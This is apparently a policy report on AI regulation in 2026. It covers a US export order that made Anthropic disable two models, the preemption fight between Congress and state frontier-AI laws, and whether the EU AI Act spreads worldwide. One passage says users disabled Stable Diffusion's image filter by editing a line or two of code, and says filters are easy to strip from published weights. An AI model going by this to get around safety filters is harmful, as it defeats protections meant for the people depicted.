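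Both grounds are open to challenge. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Anthropic's customers also never receive the weights. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. Fear of Chinese or Russian spies also does not explain well why a company needed a licence to serve ordinary customers in Canada.

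An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls before the end of the month, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

#### Telling foreigners from Americans

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

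Internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards can suggest a user's country but don't show their citizenship. In this data, a Canadian engineer living in Seattle looks like her American neighbours, and an American student in Lyon looks French. When the customer is a business, Anthropic may see only the business's account and nothing about the employee or client behind a request.

Checking passports would have reduced the problem but not removed it. Suppose a service has 40 million users in the United States, 6% of them foreign nationals, and its check is right 99% of the time. It would still turn away 376,000 Americans and admit 24,000 foreign nationals, each of whom could put it in breach of export law. Mayer Brown also describes the order as covering any "foreign person", a term that in export law normally leaves out permanent residents. On that reading, a passport would not have been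 enough to show who was covered, because many permanent residents carry foreign ones.

An order to block everyone outside the United States would have been much easier to obey. Anthropic could have blocked users by internet address, as OpenAI did in Italy within a day, and people in San Diego would have kept their access. The block would have missed some foreigners and cut off Americans abroad, but it would have left the largest national market open.

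The government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it controlled the export of encryption. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who compared the order to those controls and said that such attempts have generally failed. Netscape offered its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and weak encryption for export, but many Americans used the weak version because proving that they qualified for the strong one was a nuisance.

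#### How access returned

The first relaxation made access to Mythos depend on the user's organisation rather than on the individual. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic can easily tell whether a request comes from an approved organisation's account, and it no longer had to identify the individual user. Fable remained unavailable because it was a product for the general public and had no comparable list of customers.

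The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

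Anthropic also published its own commitments to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for the testing. It promised to tell officials promptly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards.

As one condition of the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic could have run it only in some countries, but the government had worried about foreigners everywhere, including those in America, so programmers in the United States and abroad all get more refusals.

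#### Lines a seller can observe

A deployment rule can be limited to some users only if the seller can tell, at a tolerable cost, which users it covers. Sellers can usually determine a user's country or membership of an approved organisation. Age is harder to determine, and nationality proved impractical to determine in June 2026.

Consent is even harder to check. The EU's ban on nudification permits an intimate image if the person in it has agreed, but a chatbot cannot tell from a photograph whether she has. According to the preamble, services designed for such images are expected to collect proof of consent. A general-purpose service will more likely refuse all requests to undress a recognisable person, including those the law allows. It can still limit these refusals to the EU because it can detect where the user is. A rule can therefore be easy to confine to one country and still lead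 services there to refuse far more than the law requires.

Sellers can also spend money to make a line more visible. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. A company that already had records of users' nationality could obey a second order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would be better off than in June, but a government might find such an order easier to issue because its own voters would hardly notice.

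### Weights that anyone can download

All these methods require the developer to run the model. Once it publishes the weights, others can run the model themselves, and the developer cannot check their addresses, close their accounts or switch off their access.

Suppose a developer publishes an image generator with 12 billion weights on Monday, and a European regulator orders it off the market on Friday. At two bytes per weight, the file is 24 gigabytes and takes about 32 minutes to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. By Friday thousands of people may have copies, and some will have posted them elsewhere. The developer can delete its download page and publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone replace the old one.

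Filters are also easy to remove once a model's weights are published. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, was released in 2022 with a separate program that hid sexual images, and users could disable it by editing a line or two of code. For version 2.0, Stability AI instead removed most sexual images from the training data, which affected users in every country. Many complained that the new model was worse, and within weeks the company released version 2.1, trained with a less strict filter. Users who preferred the first version could keep using it.

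Publishing a model's weights therefore changes which rules can be confined to one country. A company that runs its own image service can obey the nudification ban by applying a filter only to users in Europe, but if it publishes the weights, it cannot ensure that every copy keeps the filter. It can clean the training data or train the model to refuse, both of which affect users everywhere, or it can use a licence to bar Europeans from using the weights and hope that they obey. Of these measures, only cleaning the training data is hard for a user to reverse.

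The EU ban partly allows for this. One test is whether users can make the forbidden images without "significant technical modification". The preamble also says that the corrections expected of a provider should take account of how it released the system, including open-source releases. Deleting a line of code is presumably not a significant modification, but training the model on several thousand new pictures may be. In that case, responsibility would fall mainly on whoever did the training or made the images.

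Those people can be hard to reach. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, shown in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 22 members, the material was a page with a link to a nudification app beside their biography or portrait. They report that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, and they want the new rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well.

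Their other proposals apply to businesses that can cut off a service. App stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars would have to check who their customers are, and search engines would remove a site once the authorities had seized its domain. These measures can make an app harder to find and pay for in Europe, but they don't affect a copy of the model on someone's own computer.

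American export controls face the same difficulty. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable's demonstration, comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier models in the series. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic turn off Fable in Toronto, but it has no comparable way to turn off a Chinese model that people there have already downloaded.

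## The American dispute over who may regulate AI development

One proposal in the United States would let Congress decide how companies may develop AI, while the states would keep most of their say over how people use it. The first attempt to limit state AI laws was a broad moratorium that did not distinguish between development and use. The Senate cut it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to put a limit into the annual defence bill and failed again, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

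On 20 March 2026, the White House published a new proposal for Congress that President Trump had ordered his advisers to prepare. In it, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security (quoted in Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The proposal would also bar states from punishing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

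*White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the framework would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centres go, and control how their own agencies use AI. Kraus points out that the category of "general" laws may be narrow. A state could prosecute someone for making child abuse images with AI under its ordinary criminal law, but it might lose a statute written specifically for chatbots.

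### Whose voters decide

One argument for leaving rules on the shared model to Congress is that it is the only legislature all the model's American users elect. If California made developers remove dangerous biology from their training data, the roughly eight in nine Americans who live elsewhere would get the filtered model too, because a second pretraining run costs so much. They could not vote out the California legislators who made that choice. A California rule on age checks does not raise this problem, because it can be limited to users in the state.

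One reply is that states have always set conditions on what companies sell to their residents, and a developer that dislikes California's conditions can stop selling there. This is a good legal answer, but it is less satisfying for a voter in Ohio, who gets the filtered model anyway if the developer decides California is too valuable a market to leave.

A better reply is that a virus someone makes with a model's help in Nevada can kill people in California, who have no vote in Nevada. A state that does not regulate developers therefore also makes a choice for its neighbours. This is a reason to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, but not a reason to have no rule.

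Congress has not set a national standard for frontier developers, and the March framework proposed little to fill the gap. Kraus notes that the framework advised against creating any new federal body to write AI rules. The White House's argument therefore supports passing a federal law on development much better than it supports stopping the states from regulating development before such a law exists.

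Another argument for federal regulation is that states may lack the expertise to supervise frontier developers, a doubt Bullock (2026) raises in *Congress Should Do Something*. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Each developer pays its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being easy to satisfy. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safety practices, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

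### What California and New York require

How much the voters' argument matters also depends on what the state laws make developers do. SB 53 puts some duties on all frontier developers and others only on "large" ones, those above its revenue threshold. The main duties apply at different stages:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | Large developers | Training, internal use and release |
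| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Internal use |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Release |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Any stage |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers | Large developers | The company as an employer |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must report a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

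New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. Bullock calls the two laws' transparency provisions substantially identical. New York uses the same computation and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and its Department of Financial Services can write some additional rules.

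Neither law specifies what a developer must put in its training data or how its model should behave. A large developer has to follow a safety framework, but it writes that framework itself. People in Ohio can read the documents California requires, and they get the same model as before. A developer can satisfy both states by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The complaint that one state is governing the rest of the country is therefore a weak objection to these two laws.

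The case for preemption is stronger against laws that states might pass later, because a state rule on training data or acceptable risk could change the model for everyone. Bullock expects state legislatures to go further in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI becomes more dangerous, and considers the loss of those future laws the most serious harm from preemption. Supporters of preemption can cite the same laws as their reason for acting now.

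### Pigs, trucks and training runs

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits how states may regulate that trade when Congress has not acted. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of closely confined sows, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but raise almost none of it, so the ban mostly affected farmers in other states.

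The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Their decision removes the easiest legal argument against SB 53, since a state law is not unconstitutional merely because a developer finds it cheapest to comply everywhere.

The producers came closer to winning on their second argument. Under an older test, a court may strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices thought judges could weigh a law's burden against its benefits in this way, and five thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. Only four justices held both views, so California won five to four.

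A developer challenging a rule on training would have better facts than the pork producers had. A meat packer can keep pigs from certified farms separate from the rest. The producers said this was impractical because one pig becomes many cuts for many buyers, and the four dissenters found that plausible, but packers have since sold certified pork in California and other pork elsewhere. A developer cannot divide a model's training by customer. It would have to train a second model, apply California's rule to all its customers, or leave the state, and one more justice might agree that having to make that choice is a substantial burden.

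The developer would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the benefits. That would be hard if the rule reduced the risk of a pandemic, and even harder for SB 53, because it mostly requires very large companies to write documents.

Truck regulation may be a closer analogy than pork regulation. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver going from one state to the other would have had to stop and change them. A set of model weights, like a truck, is one object used in many states. But the Illinois law failed largely because it conflicted with rules elsewhere, and neither California nor New York requires anything of a developer that the other forbids.

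The pork ruling also protects some of SB 53's duties better than others. California's pork law applied only to meat sold in the state, but SB 53 covers a company once it starts training a frontier model, and its definition of a covered company does not mention California. This hardly matters for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because they have their headquarters in California. But a company that trained and used a model only in Texas could argue that California was regulating business with no connection to the state, and California could not rely on the pork ruling to answer that objection.

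### What happens once Congress acts

A state may be free to set a condition for sale when Congress has not legislated on the subject, but lose that freedom once Congress bars states from adding their own requirements. In an earlier pork case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk. Congress had already barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the ban was invalid because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", in the words Bullock quotes.

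On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed settling this dispute with a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, large developers would have to provide the federal government with safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

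Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. The document also listed AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, among the laws that would be preempted, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake".

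The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and the decision whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate anything that happens on or after deployment. This line runs close to the one between rules that bind everyone and rules that a company can follow in one state alone, but the two differ in at least three places:

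- **Local post-training.** A developer can often fine-tune a copy of its model for one state at modest cost. The draft treats fine-tuning as development, so a state could not require it.
- **Security after release.** Guarding the weights of a model already on sale is an activity after deployment. A state could apparently regulate it, although a developer has to protect every copy in the world to comply.
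- **Internal use.** Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but the section on state laws leaves out those words. A state could argue that a model is deployed once the company's own staff can use it.

Courts would also have to decide how to treat laws that require a result. Bullock expects them to look at a law's effect, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled on slaughterhouses, and to strike down any law that a developer can realistically obey only by changing how it trains its models. Idaho's law on children and chatbots applies to the companies that run the chatbots, but he thinks it might fall if a company can make its chatbot safe enough only through training. If someone later built a filter that worked equally well, the law would look like a rule on use, so its validity would depend on the technology available.

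### A narrower list

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which drops the general ban on state laws about AI development. It would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. This restriction has no expiry date. The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, which would include parts of SB 53, or only those that states adopt after the bill becomes law.

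The two texts treat the same state laws quite differently if a court reads them literally:

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risks before release | Barred | Barred if it counts as "new" |
| Publish a summary of training data for copyright owners | Barred | Allowed |
| Remove dangerous biology from training data | Barred | Not on the list |
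| Protect the weights of a released model | Allowed | Not on the list |
| Check the ages of chatbot users | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row is odd because the FRONTIER Act's list omits rules on training data, the clearest case of one state deciding for all the others, but includes frameworks and incident reports, which leave the model unchanged. The sponsors may have thought they had covered training anyway. The bill lets states regulate the use of AI "provided that" they impose no substantive obligations on developers about training or release, which reads as though such obligations were already barred. A developer could also argue that a state rule on training obstructs the federal scheme. But a state could reasonably respond that Congress listed three subjects and left out training data.

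The bill's federal duties are stronger than California's in some ways. Developers would have to report any theft of weights or loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The bill's basic duties would apply to a company with $50 million in revenue over three years if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development, so they would cover a start-up that spends heavily but earns too little to fall under SB 53's heavier duties.

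The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The federal government would have no other lawful way to restrict a model on that ground, so officials could no longer use export controls to do so, as they did with Anthropic in June. ARI, which had campaigned against the June draft, judged the new bill an improvement but wanted "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

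### Where the plans stood in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. By mid-September they had published no text. Stan relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state laws, let the government block unsafe models, and require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

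Other House members took the opposite approach. On 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline for federal legislation that would keep stricter state laws in force. The legislation would set a national minimum for developers, but states could still add requirements. A California rule on training, for example, could affect models used in Ohio.

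By 5 December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these plans. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January. The Justice Department's AI task force does not appear to have sued over either law. Without a federal statute on frontier developers, the task force would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments, which the pork ruling has made harder to win.

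On 15 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Both of the Obernolte-Trahan bills would leave in place laws that apply to businesses in general, so a state could still sue a developer for deceiving the public about its tests even if Congress stopped the state from writing rules for those tests.

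## Does a shared model turn one jurisdiction's rules into a global standard?

California and the EU each regulate companies whose models people use all over the world. If those companies cannot cheaply build a second model, the strictest government may end up deciding what everybody gets. For an EU rule, the argument has six premises:

1. Developers will not give up the European market.
2. The rule binds the model that all markets share.
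3. Splitting the model costs more than obeying the rule everywhere.
4. The rule demands more than developers already do.
5. The EU enforces it.
6. No other government forbids or blocks compliance.

If all six premises hold, the rule becomes worldwide practice. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, there would be only a 26% chance that all six held. The premises hold for only some rules, and published forecasts disagree partly because they concern different parts of the AI Act.

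Siegmann and Anderljung made the most confident forecast, tentatively concluding in 2022 that companies would follow parts of the Act abroad and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought companies would be most likely to do so for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely where markets are regional, as in credit scoring. They expected the EU to have more influence than the US, which seemed unlikely to pass stricter laws, or China, for which companies often already made separate products. In the same year, Alex Engler predicted a "limited" effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He expected the Act to change online platforms that connect users across borders, but to have much less effect on software that companies build separately for each client or region.

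Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more doubtful. He thinks AI better fits the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertainty try different rules and borrow what works from each other, and no single government sets the standard.

Bradford herself has become less optimistic. In 2023 she wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" (quoted in Crum). In August 2025, as the American government retreated from AI regulation, Bradford (2025) still urged Europe to take the lead. But in a later interview with the consultancy Sogeti, she said that the "high-water mark" of Europe's regulatory leadership had passed. She blamed American hostility and Europe's own fear of over-regulation. Neither lowers the cost of a second training run, so her doubts mainly concern premises 5 and 6.

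Few governments have copied the Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru among those that have, and finds similar frameworks in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. The six premises concern what companies do, so they do not depend on governments copying the Act.

### Leaving, or arriving late

Developers have already withheld several products from Europeans, and Bradford told Sogeti that some companies may leave markets whose rules diverge too far from those elsewhere. But threats to leave often come to nothing. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to remove Nazi memorabilia that was illegal to sell in France. Yahoo's founder Jerry Yang called filtering users by nationality "very naïve", but the threat of large fines made Yahoo remove the items, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025). There is also little sign that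 the AI Act has driven developers away. MLex reports that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found the GDPR was the main regulatory barrier in the period they studied.

Instead of leaving Europe altogether, a developer can keep selling an older model there and release its newest one late. If a model stays current for 13 weeks and reaches Europe after three, customers elsewhere use it for almost a quarter of that time before the company has finished its European compliance work. Premise 1 can therefore hold while a duty such as the Model Report does nothing for people outside Europe in the weeks when the model is newest. Delaying the release doesn't help a developer comply with a rule on training data, because the model's weights will still be the product of the same data.

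### What the rule attaches to

Much of the AI Act has nothing to do with shared models. Crum counts 44 of its 113 articles as specifically about high-risk systems, and he argues that companies can easily vary such systems by market, particularly when the AI is built into a car or a medical device. He compares AI applications to plug-ins. A customer can replace one model with another and lose little, whereas someone who leaves a social network loses contact with everyone on it. Engler argues that code is more flexible than manufacturing, where a factory may need another conveyor belt to make a second version of a product.

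Engler and Crum are both persuasive that applications can be divided by jurisdiction, but neither shows that the underlying model is easy to divide. Engler wrote before the EU added its duties on general-purpose models, and his reasoning about LinkedIn suggests that such models would be hard to divide. He doubted that the company could separate algorithms that learn from all its users at once, and pretraining mixes its data even more thoroughly. Crum discusses the later duties and observes that the EU supervises them centrally while leaving high-risk systems mostly to national authorities, but his argument about divisibility is still about applications.

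Rules on applications can also affect the shared model through the developer's customers. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that developers might make their models meet some EU requirements by default, so that other companies could build compliant products on them. A bank in Frankfurt that builds a credit-scoring tool on someone else's model needs to know how accurate the model is and where it fails. If enough customers ask, the developer will probably measure this once and share the results with every customer.

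A rule on training, by contrast, may not affect the shared model if it applies only to training within the jurisdiction. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. If Narayan is right, developers can train in America and still serve British customers. The law then changes where the run happens but not the model, so premise 2 holds only if the rule applies to any model offered in the jurisdiction, wherever it was trained.

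Premise 3 narrows the list of rules further. By the earlier inequality, it usually holds for rules on pretraining data, capability tests and the security of weights, and usually fails for rules on how a model answers. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* raises a different difficulty: many countries want national models trained on their own languages and cultures. An Indian who uses an Indian national model gets no benefit from a European rule, even one that is expensive to apply only in Europe, unless the model's developer also sells there. The national model does not, however, make it cheaper for OpenAI to build separate versions of its own model for different markets.

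Cheaper training would weaken premise 3. Crum cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that scale may matter less than it did. If a second training run became cheap enough, even the company in case (a) of the earlier table would build a second model.

### Rules that write down existing practice

Siegmann and Anderljung observe that a law has room to affect conduct abroad only if it is stricter than other countries' laws on at least some point. It must also be stricter than what companies already do, and it is doubtful that the safety duties are. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", and Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks about two years before the code appeared. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers increasingly set the standards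 for judging their own systems. When European officials write down what companies in San Francisco already do, the law will match the companies' worldwide conduct. An observer could easily mistake this for a Brussels effect, even though the companies' practices shaped the law.

Writing a practice into law can still change conduct. If seven of ten developers already tested whether their models help with biological weapons, a law requiring the tests would make the other three start at once. It would affect the seven only when one of them wanted to stop, perhaps because a rival had launched first. Companies sometimes loosen voluntary standards, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it narrowed its security standard to cover fewer kinds of insider. A company that has signed the Code can also revise its framework, but it has to explain the change to the AI Office.

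Crum describes the Act as mostly procedural, which suggests a limit on what can spread. Developers keep considerable freedom as long as they document and justify their choices, so two developers could comply fully and still sell models with quite different safeguards. The clearest changes in conduct so far fit this description. Developers publish summaries of their training data, and Anthropic puts a hidden mark in its models' text worldwide, but neither practice makes a model less able to help someone build a weapon.

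### What a citation shows

The largest dataset on companies' response to the AI Act comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation developed with UNESCO and describes in *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The initiative is a voluntary framework for comparing how companies govern their use of AI, and it covers 11 sectors and five regions, according to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*. The Foundation found that nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU.

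Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, gives the percentages behind that finding, from which the approximate numbers follow:

| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the dataset | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Refer to the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

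The 96 companies make up about 3% of the dataset. Roughly 34 are American, more than from any other country, and nearly 40% of the 96 are in information technology. The Foundation sees a Brussels effect in this, but calls it "not yet broad-based".

The 47% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the companies in the dataset are European. If four-fifths were based elsewhere, for example, only 4% of the non-European companies would have cited the Act, against 18% of the European ones. Companies abroad could therefore account for a large share of the citations even if most of them ignored the law.

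A citation also does not show that anyone built a model differently. Most companies in a sample this broad buy or adapt AI, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. A hospital group in Ohio, for example, can write the AI Act into its governance policy without changing any model's weights.

Some of the 96 may be obeying a law that binds them. Hajdari's article first says that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act can bind foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. According to AI World's summary of his work, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf separates direct application of EU law abroad from voluntary adoption by companies, copying by governments and absorption into international standards. Citing the Act doesn't show whether a company is bound by it or has adopted it voluntarily, or which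 customers benefit. A Japanese software company could align its governance with the Act but keep detailed logs only for clients in Europe, much as many American websites gave new privacy rights only to Europeans.

Companies find it easier to adopt policies than to carry them out. Only 12.4% of the companies worldwide require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is hopeful about the same data and expects many companies to find separate governance systems too complex, but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact".

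Better evidence would show what a developer would have done without the law. A researcher would need to compare the same developer's practices before and after a duty began, then check whether developers that do not sell in Europe made the same change at the same time. Comparing the French and Canadian versions of a shared model would not help, because they are identical whether or not the law had an effect.

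### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code offers a more direct comparison, because some developers accepted it and others did not.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
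| Not among the signatories | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and other large Chinese developers |

The list of signatories has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews (2025) counted about 26 initial signatories. Meta refused to sign. Its representative Joel Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta is still bound by the Act and has to find another way to show that it complies, as xAI must for transparency and copyright.

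Companies that decline to sign the Code go without the legal certainty it offers (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature may therefore show only that a company wanted an easier relationship with its regulator and had to change little to get it.

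The best evidence of what companies have done since then concerns the training data summary, which the Act requires of signatories and non-signatories alike. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found no simple divide between the two groups. xAI had published a summary even though it had not signed the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, which signed every chapter, had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if it is based on Luna. The developer's home country seemed to matter more, since the lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

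Meta does treat Europe differently in one respect, by withholding its image-reading models from European developers. It began doing so in 2024, before the Code existed, so its refusal to sign the Code cannot be the reason. Summaries also take little effort to write, so they are poor evidence of whether companies outside the Code test their models less thoroughly. A difference in testing would matter far more to people in other countries than a difference in summaries.

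### Enforcement

The poor quality of the summaries is a reason to doubt premise 5. The AI Accountability Lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. The lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the Commission's template calls for the main ones. Google described whole families of models in one document. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* makes a similar complaint.

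An EU regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the Act's duties on high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Bradford said in the Sogeti interview that she feared enforcement would be less resolute just as the AI race was intensifying. Crum expects fines only after a long exchange between the regulator and the company, unless an AI system causes a sudden crisis.

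However, the postponement mostly concerns applications. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, six days after the postponement took effect, and by December the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies also acted before being fined, and the lab reported that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began.

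Even patchy enforcement can affect customers worldwide, but the rule spreads as the regulator applies it. If the AI Office accepts one vague summary for a family of models, readers in Canada will get the same summary. If officials apply a strict rule leniently, the global standard can therefore be lenient too, and a company that has met it in Europe has no reason to do more elsewhere.

### When two governments want different things

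Companies used to follow the toughest standard everywhere to simplify their work, Bradford told Sogeti, but now doing so "might earn them punishment elsewhere". Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. Mok notes that the American AI plan of July 2025 proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal framework on AI risk, while China's plan, published three days later, referred to tackling algorithmic bias. If one country required models to correct false claims about the climate and another forbade it, a developer could post-train two versions from the same pretrained weights.

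A conflict over what the weights can do is harder to escape. Suppose the United States forbids American developers to let foreign officials examine the hacking abilities of their best models, while the EU requires its own experts to examine such models before they go on sale. Suppose also that an American developer has worldwide revenue of $40 billion a year and would earn $3 billion a year, after ordinary costs, from selling its best model in the EU.

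The developer could train a weaker model for Europe, one whose abilities Washington does not mind showing. The extra run costs $400 million, and the weaker model earns only $1,800 million. Keeping Europeans away from the stronger model costs another $5 million. If the developer ignores the EU's rule instead, it risks the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1,200 million. The results for the first year, in millions of dollars, are:

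| Choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a weaker model in Europe | 1,800 − 400 − 5 | 1,395 |
| Leave Europe | −5 | −5 |
| Ignore the EU and sell for the whole year | 3,000 − 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Ignore the EU, which removes the model after three months | 750 − 1,200 | −450 |
| Ignore Washington | 3,000 − American penalties | Unknown |

For the developer, offering a separate model in the EU is much better than leaving the EU market. Disobeying the EU is better still if the company can keep selling for more than about ten months before the AI Office removes the model, so the speed of enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. The European rule does not spread unless the developer defies its own government. Customers in Canada get the stronger model, which no European official has examined.

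Few companies would choose the option in the last row. The EU can cost a foreign developer no more than roughly the value of its European business, because a company that stood to lose more would leave. The home government has power over the developer's headquarters, staff, data centres and every sale abroad. Bradford imagined an American administration ordering a company to cut off services to Europe and said nothing so extreme had yet happened between the two allies. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone came close to that.

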